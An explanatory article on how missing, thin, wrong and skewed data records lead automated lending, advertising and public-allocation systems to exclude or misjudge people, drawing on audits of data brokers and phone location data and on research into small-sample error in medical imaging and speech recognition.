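# Algorithmic discrimination through data traces: how missing, thin and skewed records exclude people from automated decisions

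## What are data traces, and how do they come to decide things about people?

A data trace is a record that a person leaves by doing something, or that an institution or platform makes about them, and that a system can later use. Card payments and court hearings both leave data traces. Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies have long consulted such records before making decisions about people. They now use software to turn the records into predictions, and often let the predictions determine the decision. Researchers call it algorithmic discrimination when this practice treats some groups worse than others without good reason. Much of their research is about models that reproduce old prejudice. A smaller body of research focuses on the records themselves, because some people have almost none, some have faulty ones, and officials have watched others so closely that they have a great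 many.

A person's digital footprint consists of all the digital traces that belong to them, whether or not they created them. *Digital Footprints* (Micheli, Lutz and Büchi, 2018) names three sources: content that people create, such as blog posts; passive participation; and data that platforms generate. Passive participation takes little or no effort. *Life Online* (2017), an earlier position paper by the same researchers, gives the examples of clicking "like" and being tagged, rated or commented on by someone else. Platforms also generate data when someone switches on a connected device, which reveals an IP address (the number that identifies its connection), or clicks "like", which feeds an advertising profile. A person therefore controls only part of their footprint, and posting a lot does not guarantee a good one. Büchi and colleagues point out that young people create more online content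 than older people, but this does not show that large datasets represent the young better.

That scheme covers what people do online. Welfare offices, hospitals and police forces also create records about people, many of whom never use a computer in the process, and these records can be used to make predictions too.

### One applicant, from record to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a loan at a bank that scores its applicants. The figures here are invented, and the model is far simpler than a real lender's.

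The bank built its model before she arrived, from training data: the past cases from which a model learns its rule. Say it used 10,000 old loans. For each one the bank holds some facts about the borrower and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower defaulted within two years. A label may differ from what its users care about. The bank wants to know whether a loan will be profitable, and default within two years is simply what it has on file. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best connect the facts to the labels. Suppose the result is:

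risk of default = 0.20 − 0.01 × (years of credit history) + 0.08 × (missed payments in the past two years)

To apply this rule to the woman, the bank needs her input data, the facts about her that the formula uses. She has six years of credit history and no missed payments, so her score is 0.20 − 0.06, or 14%. The bank refuses anyone who scores above its threshold of 15%, so she gets the loan. With one missed payment, she would have scored 22% and been refused. Both inputs are proxies for her reliability, which means they are measurable variables that stand in for something the bank has not measured, as a postcode might stand in for income.

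Any threshold produces two sorts of mistake. A false positive is someone the system flags but shouldn't, here an applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is someone it should flag but doesn't, here an applicant who goes on to default. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default if they got a loan, and the threshold flags 200 people, including 60 of those 100. The bank then refuses 140 people who would have repaid and lends to 40 who will default. A looser threshold would approve some of the 140 but lead to more defaults. Analysts often grade the score itself, independent of any threshold, by its AUC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case (a defaulter) above a random negative one (a repayer). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

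The bank will find out about the 40 because defaults show up in its accounts, but it will never find out about the 140, who received no loan to repay. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the people whom earlier decisions selected. If the bank later refits its model on the loans it chose to make, its old refusals help to shape the new rule. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions create the data that shape its later decisions.

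### Four ways the record can fail

All of this assumed that the applicant's record was there, was full enough and was hers.

A loan applicant may have no record because she has never borrowed, or she may be credit invisible, meaning that no nationwide credit reporting agency holds a record on her. A bank could enter a zero for the missing data, but many systems in use return no score. Whole places can lack records too. MIT economist Catherine Tucker (2023) gives an example in *Algorithmic Exclusion*. Boston offered residents Street Bump, an app that used a phone's sensors to detect potholes as its owner drove. The app required a smartphone and plenty of mobile data, so poorer neighbourhoods sent in fewer reports, and the dataset missed potholes on streets where no user drove. Boston eventually had city staff collect the data instead. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of a group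 about whom a dataset holds a usable record, and "data desert" to mean a population or place with sparse, fragmented, outdated or absent data.

Lenders use the term **thin file** for a credit record with too few or too recent accounts to predict repayment well. A tenant can pay the rent on time for ten years and still have a thin file, because US credit scores have traditionally included mortgage payments but not rent, as Tucker (2025) notes in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*. If the tenant's only account is a year-old credit card, the invented formula gives 19% and a refusal, even though the file contains nothing bad.

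**A wrong record.** Companies that combine databases need a "key", an identifier that shows which entries belong to the same person, and they often use a phone number. US phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, according to Tucker, and some young people have reported that a recycled number merged their identity with a stranger's. One missed payment by the stranger would then move the loan applicant from 14% to 22%, even if the calculation were correct. A misspelled name can do the opposite and split one person's history into two thin records.

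People whom agencies monitor more closely can end up with more records for the same conduct. For example, one parent might pay a private therapist for help with a drinking problem, while another goes to a public clinic and the county keeps a file. If the county later scores families from its own files, the second parent will have more entries because the county was watching more closely. Lutz (2019), in *Digital Inequalities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, cites an interviewee of the political scientist Virginia Eubanks who called poor women "test subjects for surveillance technology", because government monitors them more than others. Commercial data can also expose people to harm. Citing *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* (Madden, Gilman and colleagues, 2017), Lutz notes that disadvantaged users more often fall victim to fraudulent offers and predatory websites.

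One person can have several of these problems at once. Someone whose credit file is empty may have a long police record, and neither helps much to predict whether they would repay a loan.

### Refusal with intent, without it, and without a prediction

A lender discriminates intentionally if it turns people away because of their race or sex, either openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. US lawyers call this disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended it. Some laws prohibit disparate impact unless whoever applies the rule can justify it.

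People can be excluded before an automated system makes any decision about them. Tucker observes that applicants without credit histories, formal employment records or stable addresses may never reach the stage at which the algorithm decides, so an audit of loan approvals can miss them. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people apply for loans. The system can score everyone in group A and approves 50. In group B it can score only 60 people and approves 30. An auditor who compares approval rates among scored applicants finds 50% in both groups and reports no disparity. Among all applicants, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the entire gap comes from the 40 people in group B whom the system could not score.

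### How the idea took shape

Early legal debate about "big data" was mostly about privacy, and so about people whose data companies and governments had already collected. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, turned to the people they had missed. His essay compares two imaginary Americans. A professional in Manhattan carries a smartphone, credit cards, loyalty cards and a toll transponder, and produces data all day. A part-time restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey, is paid in cash, owns no phone or computer, and pays cash on the bus. Lerman argued that the Camden man is missing from the data for systematic reasons, namely poverty, geography and way of life, so a bigger dataset of the same kind will leave him out again. He was responding to big data enthusiasts, who tolerated messy datasets because they assumed that errors are random and cancel out in a large enough sample.

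Lerman expected people who leave few data traces to be harmed in two ways. Businesses might open no shops near them and design no products for them, and governments might overlook them when planning services. He doubted that the US constitutional guarantee of equal protection would help, partly because the poor are not a protected class under it. He proposed a new principle, "data antisubordination", which would at least require public bodies to avoid treating these people worse when allocating public goods. He wanted some version of it to bind private companies as well.

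The essay relies on hypothetical cases, and its main figure for scale is that 39% of the world's population used the internet in 2013. It also omits that a man as poor as the one in Camden, living in an American city, may well have dealings with a benefits office or the police, in which case he would appear in government records even though he is missing from the shops' data.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines how employers who search data for patterns, a practice known as data mining, can disadvantage a group without meaning to. Barocas and Selbst explained the mechanism in testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2015. Someone has to translate "good employee" into a quantity that a computer can predict, and each translation may favour different people. The past examples the computer learns from may reflect prejudice, as when an employer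 has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, or they may include too few members of some groups. The available facts may also be too coarse. A university's reputation is a cheap signal, but employers who rely on it overlook capable people who studied elsewhere, and they may not want to pay for better information about them.

Proxies are the most awkward case because a model that relies on them can be accurate. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. In segregated cities, that distance can also correlate with race. Evolv dropped the variable, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no obvious point at which such a correlation becomes too strong to tolerate. They acknowledge that an employer could deliberately look for proxies to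 hide its prejudice, but they think this is the lesser worry, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that few employers would need to hide it this way.

Barocas and Selbst were pessimistic about the legal remedies. Under Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, a worker first shows that a practice has a disproportionate impact. The employer may then answer that the practice is a business necessity, and the worker may reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. An accurate model that predicts something relevant to the job will probably survive this test, however closely its inputs follow race. A faulty model should be easier to challenge, but if its labels are biased, it will appear to perform well when checked against those same labels. It is also hard to argue that an employer who bought the software from a vendor refused to fix it. This legal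 analysis does not measure how often such harm occurs, and Barocas and Selbst did not want employers to give up data mining, which they thought could also reduce discrimination.

Sociologists came to the subject through the "digital divide", which Lutz reviews at three levels. The first is access to the internet. By 2018 about 90% of Americans had it, though rural residents, people over 65 and those who had not finished high school still lagged. Access also varies in quality, since many useful tasks, such as editing a document, are harder on a phone than on a computer. The second is skills and use, which the sociologist Eszter Hargittai distinguished from access in 2002. Two people with the same connection may do very different things with it. The third is outcomes, meaning what people gain or lose offline from being online, which can differ even when their access and use are similar.

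Lutz argues that data traces belong at the third level, because online information about people can help or hurt them as much as what they do online. Most studies of the third level are surveys that ask people whether, for example, the internet has saved them money or improved their health. These studies find that skills, uses and attitudes predict the answers better than demographic traits do. Such surveys are poorly suited to studying traces, because people may not know how traces affected them. For example, a person whom a lender turned down because of a mismatched phone number may not know that the number affected the decision.

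Tucker gave the missing-data problem its own name, algorithmic exclusion, and located it in a standard equation:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the outcome to predict, such as default. X stands for the facts about one person, β for the weights learned from other people, and ε for the error that remains. In the loan example, X holds the woman's years of credit history and her missed payments, and β holds the numbers in the formula. Most concerns about algorithmic bias are about β. These include thin training data for a group, which leave β badly estimated for its members. Algorithmic exclusion arises when part of X is missing for the person the system is supposed to assess. Even if the weights were flawless, the system would have nothing to multiply them by. Tucker later compared this to a car's satellite navigation in a tunnel, where an excellent map is of little use because the device has lost the car's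 position.

The term's meaning has shifted a little. In 2023 Tucker defined exclusion as the lack of any prediction, though the same paper counted inaccurate predictions among the effects of missing data. The December 2025 version, which accompanies a proposal to write the concept into law, uses the phrase "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data", which covers inaccurate predictions as well as missing ones. Both papers mostly assume that a person is better off with an accurate prediction than without one. Tucker accepts that this is often untrue when the state makes the predictions, and someone wanted by the police or immigration authorities may be safer with no record.

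## Whose data are missing or wrong?

To find out whose data are missing, researchers need a dataset that should cover nearly everyone and a more reliable source to check it against. Several researchers have studied data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people who are not their customers. Brokers combine public records, phone locations and web tracking into profiles and "consumer scores", according to *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), an assessment of how well brokers comply with California law. General Motors, for example, sold customers' driving data without their consent to two brokers, which used the data to build risk scores for car insurers.

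### What brokers know, and about whom

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 "audiences" from 19 brokers. An audience is a group of web users who the broker believes share a trait, such as being male or liking sport. For one of three field tests, they recruited about 35,000 members of a survey panel. They then asked brokers for the age and gender linked to each panellist's cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser.

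Most brokers had no answer for most people. Eight of 14 brokers supplied a gender for fewer than 600 cookies, and the largest number from any broker was 14,342. The answers were also often wrong. Neumann and Tucker's slides for *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* give accuracy on gender as between 25.7% and 62.7%. Guessing would score 50%, and 11 of the 14 brokers fell below that. Data with high coverage can still be worthless. One broker supplied an age for 33,036 cookies, but its precision was 17.8%, against 18% by chance.

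In a follow-up study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) used five field tests and 15 brokers to examine who bears these errors. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of people who had higher incomes or lived in affluent areas, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate. Differences between brokers, including their profiling methods, explained virtually none of the variation in accuracy, although they helped explain whom each broker had profiled. Tucker told a seminar that the price of the data had no correlation with accuracy either, as Klein reports in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*.

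Occupation (white-collar or blue-collar), race, gender and household arrangements often mattered too, but the pattern varied by country and between online and offline data. In the 2019 test, brokers did better on people in the UK than on people in Australia or New Zealand. In a 2023 webinar for marketers, summarised in MSI's *Data Deserts and Algorithmic Exclusion* (2023), Tucker reported more wrong and missing predictions for people of colour, particularly Hispanic and Asian people.

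There are two possible explanations for the income gap. Neumann and colleagues link successful profiling to the time people spend online and the number of devices they own, so people with lower incomes leave too little data. Tucker had earlier suspected that brokers fail to connect the data poorer people do leave. Wealth, education and home ownership predicted errors about people's backgrounds better than errors about their interests. If a shortage of browsing data were the main problem, the opposite should hold, because browsing is the best evidence of interests. Both explanations could be true.

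### One broker against the voter file

In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, three of the same researchers (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022) measured the gap in more detail at a single broker, Experian, a credit bureau that also sells marketing data. Until April 2021, customers could upload a list of names and addresses to an Experian website and pay for extra facts about each person. The researchers took 8,930 registered voters in North Carolina from each of four ethnic groups, with the same spread of ages in each group. They uploaded all 35,720 names, bought the birth years for about 1.5 cents apiece and compared them with the voter file. They counted a record as correct only if Experian reported a firm match to the person and an exact age within a year of the true one.

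| Group | Correct age | Wrong or merely estimated age | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

The strict definition accounts for some of the gap. When the researchers also accepted ages that Experian had marked as estimates, the correct share rose to 62% for Hispanic voters and 71% for white voters, narrowing the gap from 13 points to nine. The gap is wider between Hispanic and white voters who also differ in age or neighborhood poverty. Under the strict definition, Experian had the right age for 32% of Hispanic voters under 26 and 80% of white voters aged 57 or over. It had the right age for 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest fifth of ZIP codes and 67% of white voters in the least poor fifth.

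Age, neighbourhood poverty and ethnicity are related, so Kaplan and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each one changes the odds of a missing or wrong record, holding the others constant. For a white man of average age in a ZIP code with average poverty, the chance of such a record was 40%. Being Hispanic multiplied the odds by 1.83, which raises the chance to 55%, an increase of a little over a third. Kaplan and colleagues describe a Hispanic man as 83% more likely to have a bad record, but 83% is the increase in the odds. A 40% chance means odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.83 gives odds of 1.22, which is a chance of 1.22/2.22, or 55%.

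By the same arithmetic, being 16 years older lowers the white man's risk from 40% to about 31%. Living in a ZIP code where the poverty rate is seven points higher raises it only to about 42%, although a ZIP code is a crude proxy for a person's own income. The model's AUC was 0.63, so these traits only weakly predict whose record will fail.

The study covers one broker and one state, and leaves out people who are not registered to vote. The marketing database is also legally separate from the ones Experian uses for credit, housing and employment decisions. But Experian does not seem unusual. Earlier research that Kaplan and colleagues cite found that Experian's coverage of US Facebook users was about average for brokers, and that even the broker with the best coverage under-represented younger people and people in lower-income ZIP codes.

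### Phones miss different people

Experian's records were worst for the young, but location data from phones are worst for older people. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Guha and colleagues, 2021) examined SafeGraph, a company that counted visits to shops, parks and other places using about 47 million US devices whose owners had agreed to let apps, such as those for weather or navigation, track their location. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several cities used the counts to plan their response.

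Such counts are difficult to check because there is seldom an independent record of who visited a place, but an election provides one. The researchers compared the number of people who voted in person at 558 polling places in North Carolina in November 2018, 539,607 in total, with the number of extra devices that SafeGraph detected there that day. Suppose SafeGraph normally detects 12 devices at a fire station, judging by the days before and after, and detects 32 on election day. If 1,000 people voted there, SafeGraph's coverage is (32 − 12)/1,000, or 2%.

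Coverage was about 3% at the polling places with the youngest and whitest voters and 0.7% at those with the oldest and most non-white. Across all the polling places, coverage was weakly related to age and race. Its rank correlation was −0.14 with the share of voters over 65 and −0.11 with the share who were not white, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. To check whether older people might just vote in quieter buildings, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. The correlations were more negative on election day than on any of those weekdays, which suggests that the differences in coverage came from the voters rather than the buildings.

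Coston and colleagues then calculated what would happen if officials distributed masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts. Polling places with older, less white voters had 21% of the voters but would get 13% of the masks, while those with younger, whiter voters had 25% of the voters and would get 33%. Places with older, whiter voters would get about their fair share, so looking at age alone would have missed much of the problem.

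SafeGraph had checked its own data and concluded that they represented the population well, but it did not know its users' race or age. It guessed where each device was kept overnight, assumed that the owner resembled the neighbourhood's average resident, and added up the results for the whole country. A sample can pass that test even if the phones in each neighbourhood belong mostly to its younger or whiter residents. In some neighbourhoods, SafeGraph counted four times as many devices as residents.

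The audit by Coston and colleagues is limited because it measures places rather than individuals. A rural polling place might have many older voters and a poor phone signal, in which case its young voters would be missing from the data too. This limitation hardly matters when deciding where to put a testing site, but it does matter for claims about older people in general.

Both audits also assume that voter files are accurate. Kaplan and colleagues argue that mistakes in the file would make Experian look less accurate overall without creating gaps between groups. This holds only if mistakes are equally common in every group. If one group moves house more often and the file has more of its old addresses, Experian will fail to match more of its members even where its own records are correct. The researchers reduced this risk by using only active registrations. The race field can also be wrong,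 because companies that sell voter files estimate race where voters have not stated it. A Pew Research Center study of five such companies found that they had the right race for 79% of people overall but only 67% of Black people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Evaluating the quality of national voter registration* (2026) describes how to check voter files by linking every state's file to federal records and looking for duplicates, dead voters and wrongly recorded race.

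### Access to devices, and the census

Smartphone ownership explains part of the age gap. In 2019, according to Pew figures that Coston and colleagues cite, 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had a smartphone, compared with 53% of those over 65. Cuebiq, another seller of location data, puts ownership in the older group at 61% and rising rapidly in *A cross-sector need for transparency*. Tucker broke down Census Bureau data for 2023 by age and income, and found that older and poorer people have less access to broadband and smartphones.

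Ownership explains much less of the racial gap. Pew's 2019 ownership figures were 82% for white, 80% for Latino and 79% for Black Americans. The rest of the gap may come from which apps people install, whether they share their location, or how good their signal is. Schlosser, Sekara and colleagues, in *Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling*, found in datasets from several countries that unequal access to phones and unequal use of them are distinct sources of bias. Someone can own a phone and still produce few traces. Many people have weak connections or monthly data caps, as Kannan, Overby and Narasimhan (2025) note in *Can improvements to mobile internet service help reduce digital inequality*. Blue-collar workers are also more likely to have employers who restrict phone use at work.

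The census misses some people even though it does not depend on their devices. The 2020 US census undercounted renters by 1.5% and Black Americans by 3.3%. Tucker puts the undercount of Hispanic Americans at 4.5%, while the Census Bureau estimates 4.99%. The census has also undercounted children under five for decades, according to PRB's *Counting on administrative records*. These gaps are much smaller than Experian's, but governments allocate a great deal by headcount. If a town has 10,000 Black residents and the census misses 3.3% of them, a programme that pays per head will fund only 9,670.

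Tucker illustrates the consequences with Tiberius, the system that allocated scarce COVID-19 vaccines across the US using the Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The example is plausible, but the undercounts Tucker cites come from the 2020 census, so they do not show how inaccurate the 2018 survey was or how many doses were misallocated.

### Why traces go missing

Some activity never produces a record that a company can use. A cash payment does not appear on a bank statement. Tucker points out that a credit model that requires five years of formal income history cannot assess someone who earned the same amount from informal work. Payday lenders usually don't report loans to the credit bureaus, so a borrower can repay several without the repayments appearing in their credit file.

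In other cases the records exist but nobody connects them, because the key that should link them is missing or has changed. A supermarket can use a loyalty card number, but data brokers often have to rely on names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, each of which is less stable for some people than for others. The poorest American households move often, sometimes in and out of shelters. People change their names when they marry, and survivors of domestic violence may use an alias. A work or university email address usually contains its owner's name, while a free one may contain only a nickname. Tucker relates an account, which she calls anecdotal, from mortgage lending researchers who told conference audiences that Black borrowers' loan records were harder to match because they had more misspellings and missing addresses. Tucker also thinks poorer people probably change phone numbers more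 often, but does not measure this.

Changing a phone number can seriously harm a loan applicant. Suppose the applicant in the earlier invented example, who has six years of credit history and no missed payments, changed her number after the fourth year, and the company that compiles the records matches them by phone number.

| Record | Phone number | Years of history | Missed payments | Predicted risk of default |
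|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | ends in 0142 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 − 0.04 = 16% |
| New | ends in 0187 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 − 0.02 = 18% |
| Both, correctly joined | either | 6 | 0 | 0.20 − 0.06 = 14% |

The bank refuses anyone above 15%, so it would approve her on the whole record but refuse her on either partial one, even though every entry is accurate. The company also now has two records for one person, so counting its files would overstate its coverage.

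The company could also match on names. If it joins any two records with the same name, it will reunite this woman's history but also merge strangers who share a name. If it requires the name, address and phone number to match, it will merge few strangers but split the records of many people who have moved. A mother and son who give the same phone number may end up as one customer, which is the opposite of the error a changed number causes. Lenders often have better identifiers, such as Social Security numbers, so the example shows how splitting a person's records does harm, but not how common splits are.

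Some people keep themselves out of the data by avoiding smartphones and credit cards or refusing to let apps track them, and they may have good reason. A group of Colorado Catholics bought app location data to look for gay clergy, and in 2021 the data exposed a priest who had visited gay venues. Companies also choose to leave people out. Cuebiq, for example, collects no data on minors. An accurate profile does not always benefit the person it describes. Facebook used to infer users' "ethnic affinity" from the content they engaged with. *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice* (Matthew, Miller and Tucker, 2024) found that Facebook identified Black users better in former slave states, where their engagement with cultural content was more distinctive. Whether those users benefited depends on how advertisers used the label.

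### From a gap to a decision

None of these audits followed people to see whether gaps in their data led to a refusal. A wrong gender in an advertising profile may lead only to an irrelevant advert, and the mask allocation was a calculation of what could happen. The audits also did not examine welfare or police files, where poorer people may have fuller records than richer people.

A gap in a person's data becomes harmful when an important decision depends on the data and the person has no alternative. Kaplan and colleagues describe a COVID-19 vaccination site in New York that checked people's identities against Experian's records. Some people could not get a vaccine because the check failed. The problem was solved by letting everyone who wanted a vaccine have one without proving who they were, rather than by improving the records.

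## Why do models work worse for groups with little training data?

The audits of Experian and SafeGraph looked for gaps in the data about particular people and places. But someone with a complete, accurate record can still get a bad prediction if the training data included few people like her. Estimates from a small sample are imprecise, and a rule fitted mainly to the majority may be wrong for a minority. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes the estimates more precise, but it won't correct the rule.

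### Small samples

Suppose that 10% of borrowers default in each of two groups, and that a bank estimates each group's rate from its old loans. The estimate depends partly on which borrowers happen to be in the sample. Statisticians measure this sampling error by the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of cases. With p at 10%, the formula reduces to 0.3/√n. If the bank has 10,000 old loans from one group and 100 from the other, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for the first group and 3 points for the second. About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, so the bank's estimate would usually fall between 9.4% and 10.6% for the larger group and between 4% and 16% for the smaller one.

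The error can go either way, causing false positives or false negatives. About one in every 25 samples of 100 loans would contain 16 or more defaults, which would put the whole group above the 15% threshold in the earlier loan example. With samples of 10,000 loans, this would almost never happen. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of loans, the bank needs four times as many loans to halve it, and 100 times as many to estimate the smaller group's rate as precisely as the larger group's.

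In his 2014 essay *How big data is unfair*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observed that there is by definition proportionately less data about minorities. He added that this shortage hurts a minority when its pattern differs from the majority's. If both groups follow the same pattern, they form one population for the purpose of prediction, and extra cases from either group help both.

### A majority rule applied to a minority

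Suppose a lender relies on a single signal to predict who will repay. For 95% of people the signal gives the right answer 80% of the time. For the other 5% it points the wrong way, so it is right only 20% of the time. Out of 10,000 applicants, the lender would judge this many correctly:

| | Majority (9,500) | Minority (500) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared rule | 7,600 (80%) | 100 (20%) | 7,700 (77%) |
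| A separate rule for each group | 7,600 (80%) | 400 (80%) | 8,000 (80%) |

Having a million old loans to learn from would not improve the shared rule, because 77% is the highest accuracy any single rule can reach with this signal. The problem is also hard to see in the overall accuracy, which rises by only three points with separate rules, even though accuracy for the minority rises from 20% to 80%.

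Hardt's example of a reversed signal was a social network that tries to detect fake names. A name that hardly anyone else has may well be fake among white Americans, but it is ordinary in some ethnic groups, where names vary much more. He pointed out that an overall error of 5% could mean that the network gets half of all ethnic names wrong and all other names right.

Separate rules have their own problems. The lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to and treat applicants differently because of it, which Hardt noted may be objectionable. People also belong to several overlapping groups, and each rule has to be based on a smaller sample. In the example above, the signal is wrong so often for the minority that a handful of their cases would show it. But if the signal were right for 45% of the minority rather than 20%, it would still look right more often than not in about one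 in seven samples of 100 minority cases, and a lender using such a sample would fit the minority's rule backwards.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to divide a gap in error rates between two groups into parts that need different remedies. If we drew many training sets of the same size from the same population and fitted a model to each, the models' majority vote for a person would be the "main prediction". The optimal prediction is the best that anyone could make for that person from the available facts.

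Noise is the error that remains even in the optimal prediction, because the facts don't settle the outcome. Bias is the error in the main prediction compared with the optimal one. (This is the statistician's sense of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.) Variance is the error that arises because a model fitted to one particular training set strays from the main prediction. For each group,

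error = noise + bias + variance

and the gap between groups A and B is

| (noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B) |

For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, since a model that strays from a wrong main prediction ends up right by accident.

The bank with only 100 loans from one group has a variance problem, which more loans from that group would reduce. The lender with one shared rule has a bias problem and needs a more flexible model. Neither remedy reduces noise. Reducing noise requires new facts about each person. If credit files omit rent, for example, they may contain less useful information about tenants than about homeowners, however many tenants are in the training data. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, equalising the groups' errors requires either new information or extra bias or variance. They therefore objected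 to adjusting a model to meet a fairness target before checking whether better data would help, especially in hospitals, where the adjustment may make predictions less accurate for some patients.

In one test, a model used census records of 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. As the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap in false negatives between women and men shrank by 40%. Extrapolation suggests that about four percentage points of the gap would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded facts predict pay better for male managers than for female ones. If so, recording jobs in finer categories would help more than adding people to the training data.

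A model can be more accurate for a small group than for a large one. Chen and colleagues also predicted which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. It was much less accurate for Black patients than for Hispanic patients, although the two groups died at similar rates.

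Analysts using this method can estimate variance by refitting a model on resampled data, but noise and bias are hard to measure when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues also set aside the possibility that the labels themselves are prejudiced. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups, because each model had fewer people to learn from.

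### How much other people's data helps

If separate models do worse, then one group's data must be of some use to another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how much:

error for a group = σ²/(own cases)^p + τ²/(all cases)^q + δ

The first term shrinks as the group's own sample grows, and the second shrinks as the total sample grows, whichever group the new cases come from. The last term, δ, is error that no amount of data removes.

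In an invented example, σ² and τ² are both 1, both powers are 0.5 (a square root), and δ is 10%. A group with 100 of the 10,000 cases has an error rate of 10% + 1% + 10%, or 21%. Adding 300 cases from that group lowers its error rate to about 16%. Adding 300 cases from other groups instead leaves it at 21%.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, and the balance between its terms varied considerably. In photographs of skin lesions, images from younger patients barely improved the model's performance on patients aged 55 and over, although images from older patients did help with younger ones. For book reviews, online courses and census incomes, the total amount of data mattered more than the group's own share. However, the estimates were unstable, and a range of values would have fitted about as well.

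Under this formula, early cases from a group reduce its error far more than later ones do. So if groups differ only in size, minimising error across the whole population requires giving small groups more than their share of the training data. With the powers above, a group that is 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. This weakens a common excuse for neglecting small groups, which is that they barely affect overall accuracy.

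Developers who can't collect more data sometimes count each minority case several times when they fit the model. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training data, but that a better mix of data would have helped more. On the book reviews, the repeated counting made predictions worse. Counting 100 people ten times doesn't give the model the information that 1,000 different people would. They also used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to estimate the best mix. This reduced the error for the worse-served genre without raising the overall error, but the recommended mix varied widely from one pilot sample to the next.

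### Medical images

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in all three public datasets that recorded age, the model was most accurate for patients aged 40 to 64 and less accurate for younger and older patients, who made up less of the training data. This correlation doesn't establish that having fewer examples caused the gap, because disease may also be harder to see in an X-ray at some ages.

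Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested more directly whether a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then trained it further on fixed-size sets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether the further training included only older patients or none. On skin images, leaving out one source, such as a clinic or an image collection, made the model almost 10% less accurate on images from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether more of its data would help.

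Alloula and colleagues give an explanation close to Hardt's condition. A trained model converts each image into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. If two groups' lists overlap, what the model learns from one group also applies to the other, so each group's share of the training data hardly matters. If the lists are far apart, the model needs examples from each group. They proved a limited version of this and found that it fitted their image and text data. However, their model had already been trained on some patients of every kind, so the result for older patients doesn't show that developers can leave a group out from the start.

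### Speech and dialect

Speech recognition has the longest record of such gaps. Researchers measure its accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number the speaker said. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts. The gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the part of the system that interprets sound rather than the part that predicts likely words.

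Text in African American English is scarce too, which matters because speech systems often rely on language models to choose between words that sound alike. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models. Common filters for "quality" also remove it more often than mainstream American English.

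Mojarad and Tang examined two regular features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers: dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes'", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". A dropped consonant mostly affected the transcription of that word, while a missing "is" or "are" led to more errors across the whole utterance. When both occurred together, their effects added up, with no clear sign that one amplified the other. Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to each feature did not consistently decrease. More than a third of the utterances come from interviews in the 1960s, so the study is a better guide to how these features cause errors than to how often speakers today encounter those errors.

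Training a model on equal amounts of data from each group may not make it equally accurate for all of them. Mojarad and Tang cite an experiment on Irish in which researchers balanced the training data across dialects, but accuracy still differed between dialects.

### Have larger models closed the gaps?

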